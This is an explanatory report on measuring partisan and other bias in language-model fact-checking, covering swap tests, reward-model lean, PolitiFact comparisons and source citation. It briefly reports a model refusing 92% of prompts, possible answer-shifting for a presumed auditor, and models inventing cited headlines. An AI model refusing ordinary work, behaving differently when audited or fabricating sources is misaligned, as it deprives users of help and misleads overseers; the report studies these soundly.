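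These results are old, and there is little to replace them. CheckThat! has not included check-worthiness since 2024. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the first step of fact-checking, and one that experts consider particularly important, but the 2026 tasks cover finding scientific sources, checking numerical claims and writing articles. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports that in the contests up to 2024, models trained on labelled examples consistently beat prompted language models. None of these tests included Claude Haiku 4.5, which does the sorting for truth-bot, or any other recent model. Recent models are probably better and more stable.

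*When Hate Meets Facts* also used language models to help produce its check-worthiness labels. This saves money, but if researchers score a model against labels that another model helped write, a preference the two models share will look like accuracy.

### Choosing claims by the harm they could do

Fact-checkers could also select claims by their likely consequences instead of their news value. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, sets out a method based on a study of 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading. It asks three questions in order:

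1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false understanding? A report that gets the type of plane wrong in a real air crash would not.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a specific harm? One believer was enough for the armed attack on a Washington pizza restaurant that conspiracy theorists had linked to child abuse, while a damaging consumer boycott needs thousands.
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it, now or after hearing it repeated?

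Harm here means an injury that others can verify, such as damage to health, violence, distorted public policy or losses to businesses. A false belief or a passing emotion is not enough. Evidence must also show that similar claims have caused such harm before. Some claims, such as a false story used as bait to spread a computer virus, can be assessed without considering whether people believe them.

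Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the method since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studied the first trial found that it can help direct limited resources to the most urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply the method consistently, and that researchers still need to compare its predictions with what happens.

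Selecting claims by harm rather than news value would change which politicians get checked. A president's false boast about winning an award makes news but harms almost nobody, so it would move down the list. A false health rumour from an obscure candidate could move up. If one party's falsehoods were mostly boasts and the other's were mostly about vaccines, the second party would get more scrutiny than it does when claims are selected by news value.

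Political judgment enters most clearly in deciding what counts as "distorted public policy". Suppose a false crime statistic helps to pass a stricter immigration law. The law's opponents will see a serious harm, while its supporters may see a good law supported by one bad argument. Cunliffe-Jones could answer that a policy based on a falsehood is distorted whatever its merits, but a fact-checker would still have to decide whether the statistic made any difference. Political judgment can also enter through the need for past evidence, because if researchers have studied the effects of one side's falsehoods more closely, more of that side's claims will qualify. The third question also favours checking whoever holds power, since their supporters are often better placed to act.

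Answering the first question already requires a view on whether the claim is false, so the method is better suited to ranking suspected falsehoods than to sampling claims from a speech.

### What is known about selection by party

No published study appears to have measured how often language models select each party's claims, in the United States or anywhere else. The nearest evidence is the counts of human labels above and the slightly higher rate for Democrats that ClaimBuster, an older program, produced in the 2016 primaries. There is even less evidence from outside the United States. The Arabic and Dutch parts of the 2024 contest consisted of tweets. The Spanish data included politicians' statements labelled by journalists, but the organisers offered them only for training.

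Headline scores cannot fill this gap. Li and colleagues' model found about 84% of the check-worthy sentences in the 2024 test, and about 80% of its selections were correct. That is equivalent to finding 74 of the 88 and wrongly selecting 18 others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two parties had spoken 44 of the check-worthy sentences. The same totals could then have come about like this:

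| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Check-worthy sentences | 44 | 44 |
| Found by the model | 43 (98%) | 31 (70%) |
| Other sentences wrongly selected | 3 | 15 |
| Total selected | 46 | 46 |

The model misses 30% of party B's check-worthy claims and only 2% of party A's. A third of the sentences it selects from B are not check-worthy, compared with 7% of those from A. Neither the F1 score nor a count of selected claims by party would reveal these differences. The F1 score is 0.82, the same as it would be if the model had treated the parties identically, and the model selects the same number of claims from each party.

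Researchers could calculate these figures now with a recent model and a few hours of work. ClaimBuster's public files give the speaker's party for each sentence, so they could compare the model's selections with the labels for each party. The result would reflect any preferences the labellers had, and the model may have memorised some of the labels. Using new speeches would avoid memorisation, but someone would have to label them first.

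## Experiments that change the speaker or the wording

A swap test changes only the speaker or the wording of a claim. The claim is equally true in both versions, so the facts cannot explain a difference in the verdicts.

Random instability could still explain a difference in verdicts, just as it can explain a difference in which claims a model selects. Suppose a model rates 1,000 claims with a Republican label and again with a Democratic one, and 100 verdicts differ. If 50 changed in each direction, chance alone could explain them. If the Republican version did worse in 70 cases and better in 30, claims received 40 more "False" verdicts with the Republican label, a net difference of 4 percentage points. An auditor should report both the total number of changed verdicts and the net difference.

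### Gender

In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) tested whether the speaker's gender changes models' verdicts. They took 8,243 statements from LIAR, a public dataset of claims with PolitiFact ratings, and made three versions of each, giving the speaker a neutral, male or female job title (such as Assembly Member, Assemblyman or Assemblywoman). Six models judged each version true or false in five separate runs.

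Switching between the male and female titles changed 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts, depending on the model. Chalehchaleh and colleagues attribute these changes to gender alone, but they do not report how often a model changed its verdict when the title stayed the same. They used the models' default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so many of the changes might have happened even with the same title.

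The net differences were much smaller. In the least stable model, Llama 3.2 3B, about 12.9% of verdicts changed from false to true when a woman replaced a man, and 10.7% changed from true to false, a net difference of 2.2 points against men. Two other models had net differences of 2.3 points against men, two had differences of less than a point against women, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference.

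GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts did depend on whether the title mentioned gender. The neutral title produced a different verdict from the other two, which agreed, for 7.4% of statements. The male title was the exception for 3.0% and the female title for 3.5%. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender terms trigger the model's safety training and make its answers more consistent. If so, a test with conspicuous labels could understate a bias, as could a test in which the model adapts its answers to the presumed auditor. A simpler explanation is that people rarely write "Male Judge", and unusual phrasing can change a model's answer.

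### Party labels

Most experiments with party labels have not tested how models judge whether a claim is true. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an earlier experiment on human coders. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and presented each one without a party label and with the label of the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP and the far-right FPÖ in turn. Two OpenAI models and two Meta models labelled each version positive, neutral or negative towards immigration.

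Compared with no name, the Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the SPÖ's name made it 6.7 points more likely. The FPÖ's name made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. The ÖVP's name had a small negative effect, which was statistically significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements. The ten human coders in the original experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the FPÖ.

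Vallejo Vera and Driggers also found that party names affected models more than people. In comparable analyses, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 46 percentage points for a model and 22 for a person. The 46-point effect is for a statement of average tone, which a small influence can change from neutral to positive. The 13.9-point effect is smaller because it is an average that includes statements whose tone is too clear for a party's name to make much difference.

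Using the party label to judge tone can be reasonable. One statement promised "a modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means something different from the Greens than from the FPÖ. But the truth of a factual claim, such as whether unemployment fell last year, does not depend on who makes it. The experiment shows that models use party labels to interpret statements, but it does not show that they use them to decide whether a claim is true.

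In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. They then repeated the vote, attributing every motion to each party in turn. Their Entity Bias Index is the share of motions a model supports under a party's name minus the share it supports with no party named. If a model backed 60% of the unlabelled motions and 52% of the same motions under a party's name, that party's index would be −8.

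Support for motions fell most, and most consistently, when the prompt named a right-wing or far-right party, including the Dutch PVV, Norway's FrP and Spain's Vox. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Llama 2 7B, however, tended to support motions more often when the prompt named any party, and Mistral 7B supported them less often when it named nearly any Norwegian party.

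A motion is a proposal, so these votes do not measure judgments of truth either. Chen and colleagues showed the models only the action each motion proposes, not the reasons for it. A model might therefore have used the party's name to infer the purpose of a vague proposal. Most of the models were small or are now old.

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for individual politicians. When researchers swapped the names in fixed sentences, models assigned more positive sentiment to left-leaning politicians and more negative sentiment to far-right ones. The pattern appeared in every language they tested and was stronger in larger models.

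### Unexpected opinions

An experiment on nationality suggests one way a label could affect a model's judgment. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten descriptions of the statement's author, for 192,000 ratings in total. When no author was named, agreement averaged above 90%.

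Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. It scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was Chinese. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American.

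Germani and Spitale argue that the models were comparing each statement with the view they associated with the author's country, rather than expressing hostility to Chinese people. If fact-checking models did the same with political parties, they could rate a politician who broke with the party line lower than a colleague who repeated it. But this experiment measured agreement with opinions, and models may behave differently when they rate factual claims.

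### A poster's job

The most careful swap test of truth verdicts examines the speaker's occupation rather than party. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) took claims that PolitiFact had rated and presented them as social-media posts by invented users, each with a profile. The profiles varied at random in job, age, gender, origin, education and record of earlier fact-checks. They also included details with no bearing on truth, such as star sign and favourite colour. The study classed service and manual workers as lower-status, and accountants, executives and physicians as higher-status.

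Instead of counting verdicts, AlDahoul and Zaki used the probabilities that a model assigned to "True" and "False" as its answer:

p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

Comparing values of p reveals shifts too small to change a verdict. For example, a model that goes from p = 0.60 to p = 0.61 still answers "False". The job gap is p for lower-status posters minus p for higher-status posters on the same claim, after converting both to the probit scale. When p is near 0.5, a gap of 0.01 on that scale equals a difference of about 0.4 percentage points in p.

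Developers first train a base model to continue text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually starts with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then teaches the model to produce preferred answers. AlDahoul and Zaki compared base and post-trained versions of six model families on 1,792 claims. The job gap clearly moved against lower-status posters in only two families, by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B and 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B. Both shifts are under one percentage point, and both models use an openly published post-training recipe called Tülu-3.

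The best evidence that the Tülu-3 recipe caused the shift comes from two models with the same base, Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's post-training changed the gap by −0.002, while the Tülu-3 recipe changed it by +0.021. In the models from Alibaba, Mistral and Google, the changes ranged from 0.003 to 0.012, too small to distinguish from the incidental effects of training.

In OLMo-2, the effect appeared in three runs, the second with new claims and the third with new profiles. The estimates fell from 0.043 to 0.033 to 0.023, although their margins of error overlap. When the profile presented the job on a labelled card instead of in a natural-sounding bio, the effect almost disappeared in OLMo-2 (0.001) but grew to 0.032 in Tülu-3 70B.

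AlDahoul and Zaki then examined OLMo-2's internal calculations. They wrote four versions of each poster that differed only in job, such as line cook, warehouse lead, accountant and company vice president. A model processes a prompt in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers calculated the average difference between the lists for lower-status and higher-status versions, which they call the status direction. They then added it to the model's numbers partway through a calculation to see how information about status affected the answer.

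In the base model's deeper layers, pushing its internal numbers towards lower status made "True" more likely, but a similar push in the post-trained model made "False" more likely. This reversal appeared after supervised fine-tuning. A simple classifier could identify the poster's job almost perfectly from the internal numbers at every stage of training, so training had changed how that information affected the answer rather than making the model register the job more clearly.

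The researchers found this pattern in a first run on 400 claims, though the test they had planned for that run narrowly failed. They then set their predictions before running 400 new claims, and all the predictions held. They also searched the 866,138 example conversations used in fine-tuning but could not find the cause. Those conversations contained almost no claims attributed to someone with a named job.

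At every stage, the poster's job changed the verdict in about 2% of pairs. In the base model, those changes favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points. After training, the net difference was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who looked only at verdicts would think training had made the model fairer.

On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran the test on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None was harder on lower-status posters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly easier on them, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. This null result is informative because the models did use the profiles. When a profile said that two of the poster's earlier posts had been false, every model gave the new claim a higher rating or probability of being false. But the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed in this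 case, so a test that recorded only their verdicts could miss a real effect.

Two of the seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, are part of truth-bot. In this experiment the models had no evidence to consult, which probably gave the profile more influence than it would have in a full pipeline.

The experiment is much less informative about parties. In a secondary analysis of 552 politically neutral claims, AlDahoul and Zaki labelled some posters "Proud Democrat" and others "Proud Republican". Post-training moved answers against the Republicans, relative to the Democrats, by 0.021 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.064 in Tülu-3 70B. In OLMo-2 it moved them against the Democrats by 0.024. The Tülu-3 figure is equivalent to roughly 2.6 percentage points when p is near 0.5, and is about three times that model's job effect. These figures measure what training changed, not whether the finished models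 favour a party, and AlDahoul and Zaki give no margins of error for them.

A project by Zhanar Lamasheva tests more directly whether a party label changes a model's verdict by swapping the labels on claims from the LIAR dataset. AlDahoul and Zaki cite it as a code repository created on 5 October 2026 and give no results from it. There is still almost no direct evidence on whether party labels change verdicts on contested political claims.

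### Three mistakes to avoid

Earlier stages of AlDahoul and Zaki's project went wrong in three ways, producing apparent findings that later turned out to be incorrect. An audit of party labels could go wrong in the same ways.

The first mistake was rescaling. Post-training usually makes a model better at separating true claims from false ones, which can enlarge its other reactions too. It is tempting to allow for this by multiplying the base model's gap by the improvement, s, before subtracting it:

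rescaled change = final gap − s × base gap

For one small model, s was about 2.5. The rescaled change was +0.069, which made it look as if training had turned the model against lower-status posters, but the raw change was only +0.011. Those figures imply a gap of about −0.039 before training and −0.028 after it, so the model was easier on lower-status posters both before and after. AlDahoul and Zaki recommend reporting the raw change first.

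The second mistake was ignoring what AlDahoul and Zaki call training drift, the change that training also causes in a model's reactions to irrelevant details. Training changed reactions to a favourite-colour emoji by as much as 0.029, more than the job effect in either affected family in the six-family comparison. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore counted a job effect only if it exceeded this drift. An auditor could compare the effect of party labels with that of star signs in the same way.

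The third was trusting a model that could not do the task. Of the 11 combinations of model family and size that they tried, five failed a basic check but still produced plausible-looking effects. Some could barely separate true claims from false ones, and others did not respond reliably to a poster's record of false posts. One gave the words "True" and "False" a combined probability of no more than 3%.

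### Changing one word

The wording of a claim may suggest a political side even without the speaker's name. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PolBiX* with German claims from news articles and disinformation datasets. They replaced one word or phrase in each claim with a euphemism (a gentler term) or a dysphemism (a harsher one). In one pair, "social contributions" became "mandatory contributions", which moved the claim to the political right. Annotators removed pairs whose factual meaning had changed, leaving 930 of 3,677.

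Five annotators then decided whether each replacement moved the claim left, right or neither way. They also marked words as judgemental if they contained an opinion, such as *Dreckschleudern* ("dirt slingers") for coal power plants. Six models judged the original and reworded claims.

Jakob and colleagues estimated the effects of political direction and judgemental wording together, controlling for how each model had rated the original claim. The table shows their estimates converted into changes in the odds that a model called the reworded claim true.

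| Model | Judgemental replacement instead of a non-judgemental one | Shift to the right instead of the left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −58% | −17% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | −87% | −8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −75% | −4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −60% | −18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −64% | −37% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −46% | −43% |

Judgemental wording had a statistically significant effect in all six models. When all claims were combined, political direction had a significant effect only in the two Llama models. Jakob and colleagues conclude that judgemental wording matters more, and this is clearly right for most of the models. But their political coefficient compares a neutral replacement with a right-leaning one, which covers only half the distance from left to right. Over the full distance, political direction affected Llama 4 Maverick almost as much as judgemental wording did.

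All six estimates show a preference for left-leaning wording, although four are small enough to be due to chance. The overall estimate for o4-mini combines a preference for left-leaning wording on social issues with a preference for right-leaning wording on economic ones.

Jakob and colleagues added an instruction to judge claims independently of opinions or political interpretation, but it did not reliably help. Judgemental wording still lowered the odds of a "True" verdict in all five models that gave enough answers to analyse. Llama 3.3 went from favouring left-leaning wording overall to favouring right-leaning wording on economic claims. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92% of the prompts. Jakob and colleagues interpret this as caution, but a fact-checking tool that failed to answer this often would be of little use.

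The weak political results may partly reflect unreliable labels. The annotators agreed little on political direction (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22), and most of them were economically left-wing. If many labels are wrong, a real political effect will look smaller than it is. Some of the wording changes may also have changed the factual content. For example, the published word list pairs "climate change" with "weather anomalies", which a model could be right to treat differently.

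It is also debatable whether the reaction to judgemental words is a fault. Someone who calls a power plant a "dirt slinger" has added an opinion, and that is some reason for a model to be less likely to call the sentence true. But the reaction would still lower ratings more for a party whose politicians use such words more often.

### Training on true and false statements

A model can develop a political lean even when developers train it only to prefer true statements. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training so that the model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. They took four sets of true and false statements, including scientific and everyday facts, and removed the political content they found, which was at most about 2% of any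 set. They then trained reward models of three sizes on these sets.

The researchers then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set. Larger models usually leaned further left. The left lean was strong on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

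Fulay and colleagues considered whether false statements and right-leaning ones might share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that used only short runs of words reproduced the lean for one training set but not for the other three. The cause remains unknown. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and may have made one side's more convincing. The reward models were also small and are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

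### Partisan content

A swap test would miss a lean like this because the lean depends on what a claim says. If a model accepts claims that favour unions too readily, it will give such a claim the same verdict whether the speaker is a Republican or a Democrat.

Removing the speaker's name does not remove the political content. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the text of tweets by members of the US Congress and asked it to name each author's party. It was right 64.4% of the time, although many of the tweets had no partisan content. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations did much better. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, it would tell which was which about 94% of the time. Tam could also change the model's output by strengthening this partisan signal in either direction. In one direction, the model described Medicare for All as more equitable,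 and in the other, as a nightmare for taxpayers. These results do not show that the signal affects verdicts on facts, but the signal would be available to a model that never saw the speaker's name.

Changing the wording tests slightly more than changing the speaker, but only if the factual claim stays the same. An auditor can replace "social contributions" with "mandatory contributions" and still have roughly the same claim. Replacing "unions raise wages" with "unions cost jobs" produces a different claim, and one could be true while the other is false. To compare how a model treats different claims, an auditor must measure its error rates, which again requires reference verdicts.

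## Comparing model verdicts with published fact-checks

PolitiFact has rated about 25,000 claims since 2007. DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's ratings for 6,137 of these claims.

### Matching PolitiFact's six ratings

Each model received each claim with the name of whoever had made it, and either chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answered "Not enough information". In the first round, models without web search relied only on their training. In the second round, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact articles, which software selected from a collection of about 24,000 by similarity to the claim. The table gives the macro F1 of ten of the models and versions tested.

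| Model | Web search | Claim and speaker only | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | No | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | No | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 0.27 | 0.87 |
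| GPT-4o mini Search | Yes | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Yes | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every model did poorly when answering from memory alone. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact rating for 27% of the claims, while answering "False" every time would have matched 31%. GPT-4o could decline to answer, which probably lowered its figure. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, scored only about 0.06 higher on average than standard ones.

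Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its answers. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o Search linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim, so some of its improvement came from finding the published verdict. truth-bot excludes fact-checking sites from its evidence to prevent this.

The scores are also low because the test is strict, penalizing a model as much for answering "False" when PolitiFact said "Pants on Fire" as for answering "True". Human fact-checkers often differ by one step on the rating scale too. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when it only had to choose between true and false.

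The models' input included the speaker's name, so they could also beat chance by associating certain politicians with bad ratings. Repeating the test without names would show how much of each score came from these associations.

### Summaries that contain the verdict

Every summary ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict:" and the rating. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries a model received included the matching one. A score of 0.90 therefore mostly measures how well a model finds the right article and follows its rating. It is not evidence that the model could have reached the same rating independently.

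DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by a lack of good information rather than by how they reason about it. They may be right, but this experiment can't establish it, because a model that was given the answer had little reasoning to do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) runs a fairer test on European fact-checks, using a language model to delete every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. The reporter still chose the remaining evidence, so any slant in that choice would reach the model.

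The models did not always repeat the verdict, even when it was supplied to them. GPT-4o Search, the best performer, gave the "Pants on Fire" rating to only 64% of the claims that had received it. It also used "False" too often, so it probably softened many of the harshest ratings by one step. Among politicians, this softening would mainly benefit Trump, who has far more "Pants on Fire" ratings than any prominent Democrat.

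Copying published verdicts helps only when a politician repeats a claim that someone has already checked, but a live speech may contain many new claims.

### Scores for newer models

All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. No one appears to have repeated the six-rating test with models from 2026, and the available scores for those models come from easier or different tasks.

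AlDahoul and Zaki also asked their seven commercial models for one-word verdicts on 800 PolitiFact claims, without giving them evidence or information about the speaker. They kept only claims from the two ends of PolitiFact's scale (True or Mostly True, and False or Pants on Fire). They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims that a model calls true and the share of false claims that it calls false. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 0.79, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.63 and GPT-5.4 mini 0.62.

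The two weakest models were biased towards rating claims "False". They rated 68% to 70% of the true claims false, and their overall scores imply that they also rated more than 90% of the false claims false. A model with this bias would score very well on a test made up mostly of false claims.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's estimates of how misleading claims were with PolitiFact's ratings. This model also tended to rate claims as misleading. It gave False claims an average of 0.92 and True claims an average of 0.66, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have classified the typical True claim as misleading. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.86 after seeing these averages and obtained a macro F1 of 0.70 for separating true from false claims. Only 67 of the 2,159 claims were rated True, so the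 0.66 average is imprecise.

One likely reason for the harshness is that PolitiFact selects claims that sound doubtful. A model without evidence may have little basis for a verdict except how the claim sounds.

Newer systems do much better on simple questions about current events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports 88.1% accuracy across the models it tested over 14 days. The best model scored about 95%, while GPT-5 got about one in seven questions wrong. These questions had definite answers, but there is often no definite verdict on a politician's half-truth, so the figures probably overstate how well the same models would rate a speech. Still, they suggest that a current model with good search would score well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that standard models scored from memory.

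Accuracy also depends on language. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims and found lower accuracy in Serbian, Arabic and Polish than in other languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate was lowest in Dutch (12.5%) and German (17.1%). In a country where parties campaign in different languages, a system with this kind of gap would rate some parties' claims less accurately than others'.

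### Which sources the models cite

DeVerna and colleagues also looked at where the two OpenAI search models got their information. They took reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. They measured each site's political lean using data on who had shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. Lean scores run from −1, for a site shared only by Democrats, to +1, for one shared only by Republicans.

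According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, NewsGuard rates nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, and the sources' audiences leaned left. PolitiFact was the most cited source, with a reliability score of 100 and an audience score of −0.3. The leftward skew remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact, and also when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with other researchers' ratings.

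The study does not establish what causes this skew. The models may prefer outlets that liberals read, or the search engine may return more of them. Reliable outlets may also have more Democratic readers, in which case any system that favors reliable sources would appear to lean left. The choice of claims may contribute too, since PolitiFact has checked more statements by Republicans than by Democrats, and outlets with liberal audiences may be more eager to write about the Republican statements. Finally, the measure is based on who shares a site, not on what it publishes. A government health agency's statistics would count as a left-leaning source if Democrats shared more links to the agency than Republicans did.

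An auditor could separate these explanations with a few comparisons:

- To distinguish the model from the search engine, record every page that the search returns and compare its average lean with that of the pages the model cites.
- To allow for reliability, compare how often the model cites left-leaning and right-leaning sites with the same reliability score.
- To test for a preference about names, give the model identical articles and swap the outlets they are attributed to.
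- To remove the effect of PolitiFact's choices, repeat the analysis on a random sample of both parties' checkable claims.

*An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the models themselves favour certain outlets. The researchers told GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku whether each of 12 political statements was true, then asked them to prove or disprove it using ten named outlets (four left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning). The prompts contained no articles, so a search engine's ranking could not have shaped the choice. GPT-4o mini and Claude mostly named The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and seldom named Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. Gemini named outlets from the list so rarely that its preference is unclear.

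Most of the headlines the models cited were probably invented. A news search found no close match for 97% of ChatGPT's citations and 99% of Claude's, though it could have missed some real articles. The experiment therefore measures which newspapers the models associate with a credible answer. It is weak evidence about how a current system chooses between real search results, because it used only 12 statements and models from 2024.

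### Whether slanted evidence changes the verdict

A left-leaning source list matters most if it changes verdicts. When Bakke and Heggelund slanted a pipeline's searches for or against each claim, the documents changed a great deal but the verdicts barely did. Their balanced search shared more documents with the refuting search than the supporting search did, so it may have leaned slightly against the claims.

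The verdicts probably stayed stable because the different documents contained much the same facts, since all the searches relied heavily on major news sites. The model could instead have been ignoring the documents and relying on memory, but Bakke and Heggelund's other experiment counts against this. When they removed the search, the model answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% when it had documents. It also gave the same verdict as the full pipeline on only 31% of claims.

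That model was small, and memory does influence other models' verdicts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could settle many claims without documents, and that their accuracy with documents depended on where the relevant passage appeared in the prompt. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), researchers removed the evidence for a verdict and asked the models again. The models often kept their original verdict when they should have answered that they lacked information.

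The problem was smaller in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026), where four open models reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of 300 claims paired with unrelated passages. Given the right evidence, a model with 9 billion parameters was correct on 186 claims and a larger one from the same family on 156. The larger model reached a verdict far less often and was no more accurate when it did. Switching to a larger model could therefore change how many of a politician's claims a pipeline rates "Unverifiable", and so change the headline score.

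Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested how models respond when evidence conflicts with their memory. They first asked seven models about claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and a set of numerical claims, repeating each question to see whether the answer was stable. They then showed a model the real evidence if its answer was wrong, or false evidence, made by altering names or meanings in the real evidence, if its answer was right. The table covers claims on which a model had given the same answer every time.

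| Model | Kept a right answer despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong answer given real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

GPT-4o mini gave up most of its right answers when the evidence was false and kept most of its wrong ones when the evidence was good. Even Qwen3 32B, which judged about 88% of the claims correctly from memory, was right about only 45% after it saw the false evidence. Developers have since replaced several of these models, and Sun and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 3 handled conflicts between memory and evidence better, so current models may also handle them better.

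These results suggest that choosing between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would change few verdicts when both report the same figures, as in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment. Many verdicts could change if the outlets report different figures or one side leaves out the decisive fact. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gives a small real example with two fact-checking bots, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, each restricted to certain web sources. The bots' accuracy depended partly on those sources, and access to a fact-checking site helped them reach correct verdicts.

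Recent events are harder to check because a model's memory is out of date. Sun and colleagues collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had wrongly rejected when answering from memory, then supplied accurate evidence. Llama 3 8B then rejected only 3% of the claims, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected 74%. Governments announce many new figures, so a model that tends to reject unfamiliar facts could give lower ratings to whichever party is in power.

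### Errors by party

None of these studies reports how often models wrongly flag or wrongly clear each party's claims. DeVerna and colleagues' public data identify who made every claim, so another researcher could add the speakers' parties and calculate these error rates. The closest evidence is from AlDahoul and Zaki, who found that models from three families were less likely to call a post false if its author's profile read "Proud Democrat" than if it gave no party. However, the posts were politically neutral, and disclosing any political identity might have the same effect.

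Overall accuracy can be the same for two parties even when the model's errors mostly hurt one and help the other. Suppose parties A and B each have 50 true claims and 50 false ones. The model catches 48 of A's false claims and wrongly flags 18 of its true ones. It catches only 32 of B's false claims and wrongly flags two of its true ones. It is right on 80 of each party's 100 claims, yet it rates 66 of A's claims false and only 34 of B's. Combining the two parties' results also hides the difference, because the totals are balanced at 20 missed falsehoods and 20 wrong flags.

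A model can also affect the parties differently even when it applies the same standard to both. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, counted PolitiFact's checks from the first five months of 2025 and found that PolitiFact had rated 85% of Republicans' claims on the false side, compared with 39% of Democrats'. Suppose, for illustration, that those ratings were all correct and that the same claims went to a model about as harsh as GPT-5.4 mini, which flags 94% of false claims and 69% of true ones, whichever party made them.

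| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact puts on the false side | 85% | 39% |
| Model rates false | 90% | 79% |
| Model agrees with PolitiFact | 85% | 56% |
| Model wrongly flags, out of all the party's claims | 10% | 42% |

The gap between the parties' adverse ratings shrinks from 46 percentage points in PolitiFact's ratings to 11 in the model's because the model wrongly rejects most true claims, and Democrats made more of the true claims in this sample. A critic who thinks PolitiFact is unfair to Republicans might see the model as more balanced, but its ratings don't specifically favor Republicans.

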